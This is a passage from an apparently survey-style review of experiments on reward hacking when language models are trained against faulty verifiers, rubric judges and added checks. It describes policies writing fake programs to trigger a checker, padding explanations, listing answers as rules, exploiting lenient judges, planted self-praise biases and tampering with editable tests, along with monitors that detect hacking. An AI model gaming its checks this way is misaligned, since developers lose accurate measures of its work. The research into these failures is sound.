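Li and colleagues used a tiny transformer, but several teams have run similar experiments on language models. These teams either build known faults into a verifier or compare verifiers of known quality, and they measure the true reward during training. They change only the verifier, so each run serves as a control for the others.

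### Trigger words in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could add one fault at a time and still know the true reward of every output. In some runs, the checker accepted any output that contained a certain word. A rule checker would behave similarly if a developer added a fallback that wrongly accepted outputs containing a stock phrase.

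Each run lasted 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on new problems afterwards.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
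| Accepts any output with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems with the sampling settings used in training. Random errors mostly lowered accuracy by a few points, although rejecting half of the correct answers lowered OLMo's by 13.5 points.

The two trigger words had very different effects because of what the policy wrote along with them. With "Certainly", it opened with that word and then solved the problem, usually correctly. Once every output contained the word, every output got the same reward, so the policy stopped improving. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the result. The pattern was the same with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that fault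 in the verifier did it no harm.

A checker with fewer errors can also train a less accurate policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker accepted a smaller range of wrong answers, but the policies trained with it were less accurate, especially for OLMo. They probably learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

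### Starting frequency and conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues explain the effect of a trigger by how often it appears at the start and how good the outputs that contain it are. They measure the second factor with the trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of outputs that contain trigger *t*, and *A*\*(*y*) is the advantage that output *y* would get from a perfect verifier. In a group of four answers with two correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If a phrase appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage in that group is −1/3.

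They then tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one OLMo run for each. All the phrases appeared in 5 to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. They published the details of four:

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 0.72 |
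| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Gupta and Joshi give the rule that damage follows the product of the two factors. The product is about −0.017 (0.128 × −0.13) for "reason step by" and half as large for "let me verify". The policy dropped "let me verify" and learned arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect checker. With "reason step by", it kept repeating its instructions and never answered.

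The product is useful only for comparing triggers with the same sign. The product for "to the result" is twice as large as the one for "reason step by", but "to the result" did far less damage. A phrase with a positive conditional advantage tends to come with correct work, so the policy can use it and still solve the problem, and training then levels off. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage comes with bad work, and the outcome depends on whether training reinforces the phrase before the policy learns to avoid it. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but never multiply them, and four examples are too few to establish a formula.

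Gupta and Joshi also made the triggers unreliable. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. When it worked half the time, the policy did not exploit it and learned almost normally. They attribute this to a conditional advantage that is too low. But conditional advantage depends on the true reward, so it doesn't change when the trigger fools the verifier less often.

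A simpler explanation is that, as with the lone bracket, the hack gets more reward than honest attempts only while the verifier accepts it more often than the policy solves problems. If the trigger works half the time, honest attempts get more reward once the policy solves more than half of the problems. If it works 80% of the time, the policy has to solve more than 80%, which Qwen can only just do. This fits Qwen's run at 80%, which began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100.

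Another experiment used the perfect checker on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps was enough to prevent most of the loss in runs that had levelled off, but a run that had collapsed needed it every second step. The policy usually kept the trigger but also learned to solve the problem. The faulty checker then gave every output the same score, so only the steps with the perfect checker had any effect.

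### When rejecting correct answers changes behaviour

Egashira and colleagues found that even extreme false negatives only delayed learning. In one run, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) is less reassuring about LLM judges. It finds that the errors that carry over to new problems are structured false negatives, where the judge tends to reject correct answers of a certain kind. A mild tendency in the judge can become a strict rule in the policy. The two results are compatible, since Qwen's switch to Chinese is such a rule and counted as harmless only because the true reward measured only arithmetic.

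Egashira and colleagues also combined the rejection of English answers with the "Certainly" fault. This in effect added a badly designed veto, since an English output failed even if it contained the word. The veto helped Qwen, because a policy that answers in Chinese seldom writes "Certainly". But OLMo, which had levelled off with the "Certainly" fault alone, collapsed completely under the combination. It may have learned to pass both checks with repetitive text containing "Certainly", although the researchers don't establish the cause.

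### Seven faulty verifiers for access rules

The arithmetic checker looks only at the final answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can also grade the reasons exactly. The task uses sets of access rules, each of which allows or blocks actions on a computer system based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

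The policy has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible. A perfect explanation names a minimal set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features' values. The true reward is the F1 score of the named features, minus small penalties for excessive length or misstating the decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues made seven faulty verifiers, each of which gets one part of this grading wrong. Before training, they measured two properties of each verifier on explanations of known quality. The first, selection error, is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The second is whether the verifier is optimistic, meaning it scores explanations above their true reward on average, or pessimistic, meaning it scores them below it.

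As an example of selection error, suppose three features settle a decision and the true reward is an explanation's F1 score for naming them. An explanation that names exactly those three has an F1 of 1. One that names only two of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.80. One that names all three and five irrelevant features has a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.55. A "sufficiency" verifier measures only how far the named features settle the decision, so it gives full marks to the exact explanation and the padded one, and a lower score to the one with two features. Of the three possible pairs, it ranks one correctly, ranks one incorrectly and ties on one. A tie counts as half an error, so the selection error is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

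The policy was Qwen3-4B, which began with a true reward of 0.731. Each run lasted 150 steps. Where the table has two values, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | True reward after training | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
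| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the explanation | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse groups | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
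| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| LLM judge | Relies on Claude Haiku to read the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

(The judge's selection error comes from a separate test on the training rules.)

With the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, the policy learned to name more features than it needed. In one late example, it named eight features when three were enough to settle the decision. The sufficiency verifier's score reached 0.940 in a run where the true reward had fallen to 0.667. Policies trained on the exact reward named fewer features as training went on.

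Learning stalled with the outcome-only verifier because nearly every output stated the decision correctly and so got the same score. This left the policy nothing to learn from on 137 of 150 steps.

Noise weakened the signal, because a verifier that misreads each feature with a probability of 15% will misread at least one of ten features in about 80% of explanations. At that noise level, the policies ended slightly worse than they began. The noisy verifiers scored the policies too low, so a developer would at least not have mistaken these runs for successes.

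The coarse, outdated and judge-based verifiers did little or no harm. The outdated verifier scored its final policies more than 0.3 too low, but it still ranked most explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on the ranking within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to hack the LLM judge, which scored explanations well above their true reward at the start of training. But when they tested the judge on the training rules, it scored slightly too low and made few ranking errors, and the run went well. This result comes from a single run with one judge.

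### Predicting the damage, and repeating the experiment

Selection error alone doesn't predict the loss. The outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error but did less damage than the sufficiency verifier, because it rarely changed the policy at all. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore fitted

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where damage is the true reward lost relative to training on the exact reward, *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of steps with a learning signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones.

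In the first sufficiency run, *u* was 82/150, or 0.55, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.208 × 0.55, or about 0.21. The actual loss was 0.20. For the outcome-only verifier, it gives 0.08, only half of the actual loss of 0.16. (The published fit used selection errors from the training rules, so these figures are approximate.)

An optimistic verifier may do more damage because it rewards a bad behaviour that the policy can adopt, while a pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good behaviour. But the researchers fitted the formula after seeing these runs, and the half that covers optimistic verifiers is based on six runs with four verifiers.

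They then repeated the experiment with different training software, two models and several other changes to the setup. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The recall-only verifier lowered it by even more. Optimistic verifiers again had the larger constant, but the ratio between the two constants could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5.

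The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward by 0.218 on average in the original runs but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested whether the number of trainable weights, numerical precision or more training explained the difference, and none did. The starting model affected whether hacking emerged. After more initial fine-tuning, the drop for Phi-3.5-mini grew from 0.017 to 0.087, possibly because a more competent model can better exploit the verifier. Selection error and optimism can therefore help predict the kind of failure, but not yet its severity.

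Testing the trained policies on real access rules would not have exposed the padding. On those rules, a policy trained on the sufficiency verifier named nearly every feature and got the highest average F1 of any model tested (0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for policies trained on the exact reward), though its precision was tied for the lowest.

### Logic rules that only list the answers

The sufficiency verifier could not penalise extra features. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar gap in a logic task and closed it. The policy sees descriptions of several eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that separates them. A good rule might be "a train heads east if it has a red car".

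The ordinary verifier applies the rule to the trains and checks that the rule labels each one correctly. A policy can pass without finding a pattern by writing "train 0 heads east, train 3 heads east" and so on. In a less obvious version, a train heads east if it has car 0_1 or car 3_1, which looks like a general rule but still names individual objects.

The stricter verifier renames every train and car, then applies the policy's rule to the renamed problem. Colours and other attributes stay the same, so a rule about red cars still works, but one about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. Helff and colleagues call the original and renamed problems isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under different names.

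They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps, one with each verifier, and scored both with both verifiers. For the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary verifier's score then kept rising while the stricter verifier's score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points, out of a maximum reward of 10. For the copy trained with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

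This is the clearest case in which a stricter check removed a hack. The check works much like a veto, because renaming doesn't change the verdict on a rule that names no individual objects. It also doesn't judge style or quality, so it gives the policy nothing new to imitate. However, there was only one run with each verifier. Renaming also can't detect a rule that lists each eastbound train by its attributes, such as "a red car and a short blue car, or a long green car and...". Such a list could pass both checks without capturing the intended pattern.

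Helff and colleagues also used the renaming test on released models. On 184 of the 250 hardest problems, GPT-5-nano gave rules that passed the ordinary check but failed this test. GPT-5-mini did so on none of 1,000 problems at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. None of the models trained without RLVR did this, but neither did two of the three Olmo models trained with it, so RLVR doesn't always produce this behaviour. OpenAI's training methods are not public, and only the two Olmo training runs isolate the verifier's effect.

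### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

For questions with no single correct answer, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics the same and changed the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the oracle.

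At checkpoints every 25 training steps, they looked at criteria that the judge had just started to mark as met. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| | Weak judge, medical | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medical | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
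| New credits that were wrong, during training | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The increase in the rate of wrong credits is better evidence of hacking than the rate itself. Even without hacking, a judge that scores borderline criteria inconsistently will sometimes award new credits by mistake. Such mistakes could account for some or all of the strong judge's wrong credits, but a rise from 39% to 65% is harder to explain this way. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase of about 25 points with the weak judge.

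On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Training with the weak judge was still better than no training, but continuing past step 200 undid some of the gain.

The judges made ordinary mistakes. Of the 53,447 times they wrongly gave credit, 36% were for meeting only part of a criterion, such as naming two items when it required three. About 35% were for something the response never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation, and 29% were for content that was related but not what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. The policy produced more of the answers that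 the judge already graded too generously, and did not need to discover a strange string like the lone bracket in mathematics.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without the panel's scores. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, this likelihood stopped rising partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the judge's score kept rising. The method uses information from the rubric that the judge's verdicts don't contain, so it doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof about training records.

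### Why the better judge did not repair the rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly even if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

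On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something. For example, a rubric might give credit for each of five symptoms but take nothing away for a sixth that is false. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. A better judge would recognise the five symptoms more accurately, but the rubric would still have no penalty for the sixth.

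The strong judge still helped. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 points with the strong judge and 1.65 with the weak one.

The remaining loss may be smaller than it appears. The instructions for judging without a rubric told the panel to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors, which favours the untrained model's style. Longer answers also contain more false claims because they contain more claims. When the policy met more of the presence criteria, the number of false claims rose, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Training a policy on the same rubrics with more criteria for errors and padding would test this explanation directly, but nobody did this.

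### Planted biases and when policies find them

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a rubric judge and measured how long the policy took to exploit them. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a certain feature unrelated to the task. The feature was a favoured word or phrase, a warm or reassuring tone, praise for the response itself or a rigid format.

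Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. They marked the start of hacking as the step where the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs.

They also calculated an odds ratio from outputs in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain it, the ratio is 0.25/0.11, or 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

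| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking | Benchmark score after training | Score after training without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Word choice | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Word choice | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
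| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

On both datasets, hacking began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. With three runs per dataset, this ordering would occur by chance only one time in 36, so the pattern is probably real. It also fits the trigger-phrase experiment, where learning the task could make a phrase more common if the phrase tended to accompany correct answers. But the biases that took longest to appear did the most damage. Self-praise started after step 450 on both datasets, so a developer who checked only the first few hundred steps would have missed it. It left the policies below their untrained scores of 31.7 and 42.8.

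Wang and colleagues suggest that the other two biases went unexploited because the features were too rare. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a policy has to produce a hack before training can reinforce it. One of its judges accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around the result. In one run, the policy began exploiting this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy, which had not been seeded with the behaviour, wrote 5 such answers in 76,800 and never exploited the judge.

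Once hacking started, it spread faster when the feature was easier for the policy to produce. In most of Wang and colleagues' runs, the share of outputs with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The rigid format spread much more slowly. When they asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the rigid format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time.

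Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking start sooner but did not change the order in which the policies found the biases. It also had little effect on how fast a bias spread afterwards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which strengthens small bonuses and may partly explain this.

The team then tested whether a monitor could find the start of hacking from the outputs and total scores alone. A language model that examined 16 checkpoints separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. An agent detected it in all six by comparing early and late outputs, forming a hypothesis and searching for the point of change. Its estimate of when hacking began was within 16 steps of the reference point in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where a format bias had emerged gradually. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false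 alarm.

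## What separates checks that helped from checks that hurt

The table compares the main cases from mathematics, code, vision and agents. It includes two checks that helped. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a small judge for rejected answers, and *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used formal proofs to confirm majority votes. Where an outcome has two figures, the first comes from the comparison run.

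| Field | Added check | How it entered | What the policy exploited | Comparison run? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Off-the-shelf 1.5B judge | Fallback | Nothing found | Yes | Helped: 55.0%, 57.3% |
| Mathematics | Fine-tuned 1.5B judge | Fallback | Brackets, gibberish | Yes | Hurt: hacking on three datasets |
| Mathematics | TinyV | Fallback | Nothing reported | Yes | Helped: 51.8%, 54.5% |
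| Mathematics | JURY-RL | Veto | Nothing reported | Yes | Helped: 32.6%, 35.4% |
| Mathematics | Step scores, summed | Bonus | Planning without solving | Yes | Hurt: 48.3%, about 30% |
| Mathematics | Step scores, minimum | Bonus | Repetition, at double weight | Yes, with more answer keys | Helped: 48.3%, 53.3% |
| Mathematics | Step scores when all answers fail (VeriGate) | Fallback for whole groups | Nothing found | Yes | Helped by about 3 points |
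| Code | About 100 extra tests | Close to a veto | Nothing that spread | Yes | Almost no difference |
| Code | Judge of tampering with editable tests | Penalty | Tampering it missed | Yes | Recovered half the lost accuracy |
| Code | Check that a GPU kernel runs | Veto | Trivial kernels | Yes | Helped, then levelled off |
| Vision | Judge of each editing turn, fixed weight | Bonus | Endless inspection | Yes | Hurt: 0.413, 0.334 |
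| Vision | Same judge, weight cut to zero | Bonus | Nothing found | Yes | Helped: 0.413, 0.447 |
| Vision | List of visible objects | Bonus | Probably object names | Yes | Hurt: hacking up 2 to 3 points |
| Vision | Penalty for surplus boxes | Multiplier | Nothing found | Yes | Helped: 11.8, 21.1 mAP |
| Agents | Pay for each successful tool call | Bonus | A review tool that never fails | No | No briefs finished |
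| Agents | Style check on messages | Veto | Nothing found | No figures | Exploit disappeared |

Sixteen cases are too few to test eight predictors statistically. They are also not a random sample, since teams tend to publish methods that work and striking failures.

In the table, every check that hurt could add reward that the original check would not have given, either as a fallback or as a bonus. None of the vetoes or penalties there made a run worse. This is weaker evidence for vetoes than it seems, because developers usually add them after seeing a hack, when there is a lot of lost performance to regain, whereas they add fallbacks and bonuses to runs that already work. Vetoes can also go wrong, as when Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected answers in English and one model went from a plateau to a collapse.

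### Accuracy and the direction of errors

A check's average accuracy, the figure developers usually have, is a poor predictor of whether it will help or hurt. The fine-tuned judge had better precision and recall than the off-the-shelf one, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. Cheng and colleagues' process reward model (PRM) had an F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, where the previous best was 56.5. Training on its summed scores still collapsed. The same PRM helped when they used the minimum score, and the video judge also hurt in one run and helped in another. Accuracy can't explain either difference, because each pair of runs used the same check.

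JURY-RL is another exception. About 84.5% of the answers its proof system accepted were correct, compared with 98% for the rule checker and fine-tuned judge together, but only the rule checker and judge led to hacking.

Accuracy matters when it is low. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Beyond that, more accuracy may not help much. They also report that xVerify was far more accurate than the rule checker Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

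A verifier's bias towards accepting is a better predictor of whether it will hurt. A policy can't earn reward from a rejection, so every hack in the table needed a false positive or a bonus for bad work. JURY-RL shows that false negatives can matter little. Its system recognised about 30% of correct answers with one attempt at each proof and nearly 90% with 16 attempts, while precision stayed near 85%. The policies trained under the two settings ended up about equally accurate.

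Many checks that accept too much do no harm. The three-test suites in Zhang's experiment accepted too much, and so did the off-the-shelf judge. Researchers also disagree about what to aim for. Gupta and Joshi found that some recommend favouring precision, while others recommend maximising Youden's index.

### Errors the policy can reach and reuse

A policy can't exploit a verifier's error if it never produces outputs that trigger it, which is why Omni-Judge's vulnerability to chat-formatting strings did no harm. But triggering an error doesn't always lead a policy to exploit it. Zhang's policies regularly wrote wrong programs that passed the tests, and these programs did not become more common.

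These cases differ more clearly in whether the same error can be exploited across prompts. The lone bracket, the review tool and one more look at the footage work on almost any task, and all three came to dominate. A gap in one task's tests can be exploited only on that task.

The off-the-shelf judge doesn't fit so easily, because it accepted lone symbols almost as often as the fine-tuned judge. However, the measured rates are averages over different symbols, because Huang and colleagues drew one answer at random from each type of nonsense for each problem. A judge that almost always accepts "{" but rejects most other symbols could therefore have the same rate as one that accepts every symbol a quarter of the time, though only the first would give the policy a reliable hack. The two judges may differ in this way, but checking would require separate rates for each symbol.

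If the policy can alter the check, the damage can be extreme, as in Wu and Tang's runs with editable tests. This doesn't always happen. Six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models never learned to use the loophole under reinforcement learning alone. Tampering also doesn't explain any of the harm from added checks in the table, because the policy couldn't edit any of the checks that hurt. Protecting the grader is still worthwhile, and Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark of tool-using agents where doing so cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

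### Passing the check without doing the task

In most cases, a check hurt when the policy could satisfy it without doing the task. The policy could do this with a bracket, a plan, a review of empty slides or another look at the same clip. The surplus-box penalty and the extra tests helped because the policy could not avoid the penalty or pass the tests that way.

Some helpful checks are also easy to satisfy. Any polite sentence passes the style check on an agent's messages, and a trivial kernel passes the check for GPU programs. These checks add no reward by themselves, so passing them gives the policy no reward it couldn't already get. The difference between helpful and harmful checks is therefore whether passing them without doing the task raises the total reward. The video judge is consistent with this, because its scores stopped adding to the reward once its weight reached zero.

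Two cases still don't fit this pattern well. The off-the-shelf judge accepted a lot of nonsense and would have rewarded it. In the run with minimum step scores, an empty pleasantry could still have earned a good score on the 90% of problems without an answer key, yet the policy didn't learn to write one.

This predictor is also easy to apply after training because it is close to the definition of reward hacking. Before training, it is limited by the developer's ability to think of the low-effort output that the check would reward. Most people would notice that a model can call a review tool forever, but fewer would think of a bracket.

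### Scarce reward and long runs

A policy that can rarely earn reward without hacking has a stronger incentive to hack, as Wu and Tang showed. This may also be why replacing the outcome reward with a PRM ruined Agrawal and colleagues' 1.5B policy but hardly affected their 7B one.

The video agent is a counterexample, because the judge did the most harm on Content Selection, the easiest of its four tasks. Scarce reward probably affects how attractive a hack is, but a bonus can be attractive even when honest work earns a high reward.

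Training length is a weaker predictor. Hacking began around step 450 with the fine-tuned judge and at step 270 with the minimum step scores alone, so shorter runs would have missed it. But the summed scores failed at step 25, while Zhang saw no rise in false positives over 800 steps. A longer run gives the policy more time to find a hack if one exists, so "nothing found" in the table applies only to the length of training each team tried.

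### Why the policy did not hack TinyV

TinyV is the same size as the fine-tuned judge and also sees the question, the answer key and the policy's final answer. One of the policies trained with it was also Qwen2.5-7B.

The fallback had many wrongly rejected answers to recover. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 rejected answers to problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics collection, and found that 38.5% were correct. Early in training, the rule checker found no correct answer for half of the problems, while LLM judges found none for only 35%. Xu and colleagues also chose to train the policy on 5,000 problems for which the rule checker had rejected correct answers, which favoured a fallback.

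Most of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard to grade with rules. It accounts for about 95% of the average gain for Qwen2.5-7B and 57% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the other three benchmarks, the gains averaged 0.2 and 1.6 points, respectively. An LLM graded HardVerify-Math, so part of the gain there may come from policies learning to write answers that LLM graders accept.

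Xu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, false negatives make each training update smaller. The proof doesn't cover false positives, so it can't show whether the benefits of a particular fallback outweigh its mistakes.

TinyV outputs "True" or "False" without reasoning first, but this is unlikely to fully explain its success. Xu and colleagues also trained a version that reasons before its verdict, and policies trained with it did about as well. They rejected that version because training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

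The training data may matter more. TinyV learned from 159,000 examples, half of them labelled as wrong answers, while Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on about 20,000. Seeing more wrong answers could make a judge stricter in general, even if none of them is a lone bracket.

The run may also have ended too soon for hacking to appear. Twelve passes through 5,000 problems in batches of 128 come to about 470 steps. Hacking of the fine-tuned judge began just before that point on one dataset and earlier on the other two, although steps in the two studies may not be equivalent.

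Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's false-positive rate or an oracle's scores during the runs that used TinyV. The benchmark results rule out a collapse but not a modest amount of hacking. Still, the judge that failed may need more explanation than TinyV, because the two teams tried six small judges as fallbacks, counting both versions of TinyV, and reported hacking with only one.

### A proof as a veto on the majority

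JURY-RL uses three models to check a majority answer. One translates the problem and the answer into Lean, another checks the translation, and a third tries to prove the statement. If *m* is the majority answer and δ is 1 when the proof succeeds and 0 otherwise, answer *a<sub>i</sub>* earns

$$r_i = \delta\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = m] + (1-\delta)\,f_i$$

where **1** is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the reward used when there is no proof.

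Lean accepts only valid proofs, so the 15.5% of accepted answers that were wrong came mostly from faulty translations. The policy supplies only a final answer, so it has little opportunity to influence the translation. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 96.1% of correct answers, compared with 88.0% for the Lean check, but 24.1% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

Chen and colleagues tried several choices of *f<sub>i</sub>*. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

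| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote, no proofs | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof, otherwise nothing | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, otherwise a random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Proof, otherwise the majority answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero (JURY-RL) | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

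Using the proof alone as a strict veto improved on majority voting by only 0.8 points on average. ResZero, the reward JURY-RL uses when the proof fails, added another 1.3 points.

ResZero slightly penalises the majority answer and rewards the others, with larger rewards for those that agree with each other. If five answers agree and the other three are all different, the five get −0.002 each and the three get +0.004 each. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, however small they are, so the advantages become −0.77 and +1.29. Most of the rewarded answers are wrong. Even when the majority was wrong, 78 to 85% of groups contained no correct answer.

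Chen and colleagues say this helps because it keeps the policy's answers varied, whereas majority voting soon settles on one. The design probably also limits hacking. A wrong answer loses its reward once it becomes the majority answer, so no single hack can keep growing on a problem without a false proof.

In the run that rewarded the majority answer when the proof failed, the formula gives every majority answer a 1 whether or not there is a proof. That makes it the same as the ordinary majority-voting run, yet the two scores differ by more than 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B. If the code follows the formula, the gap can only be chance, though Chen and colleagues take the low score as evidence that rewarding an unverified majority speeds up collapse. The gap is also larger than JURY-RL's advantage over majority voting on any of the three models. Majority voting is prone to collapse, so its results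 may vary more than those of other rewards. Even so, the evidence that JURY-RL beats it is weaker than the table suggests.

### Is this just careless design?

Several of these failures can fairly be blamed on badly designed rewards, and in those cases a verifier added with care would have been harmless. A developer could have predicted from the design that an agent can call a review tool forever, or that a policy can edit its own tests. Rewarding the sum of step scores has a similar flaw, but summing later rewards is standard in reinforcement learning, so if that choice was careless, the whole field shared the mistake.

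The objection is weaker for the fine-tuned judge, which had done well on labelled answers, and for Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen PRM, which had withstood a gradient-based attack. In both cases, a reasonable test had not revealed the problem. If every design that fails counts as careless, the objection can't be wrong, but it also doesn't help a developer choose the next design.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that the problem is structural because a reward compresses everything the designer cares about into a number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. Training then pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. On this view, a veto helps by distinguishing between some of the outputs that the first check scored the same, while a fallback gives full marks to more outputs.

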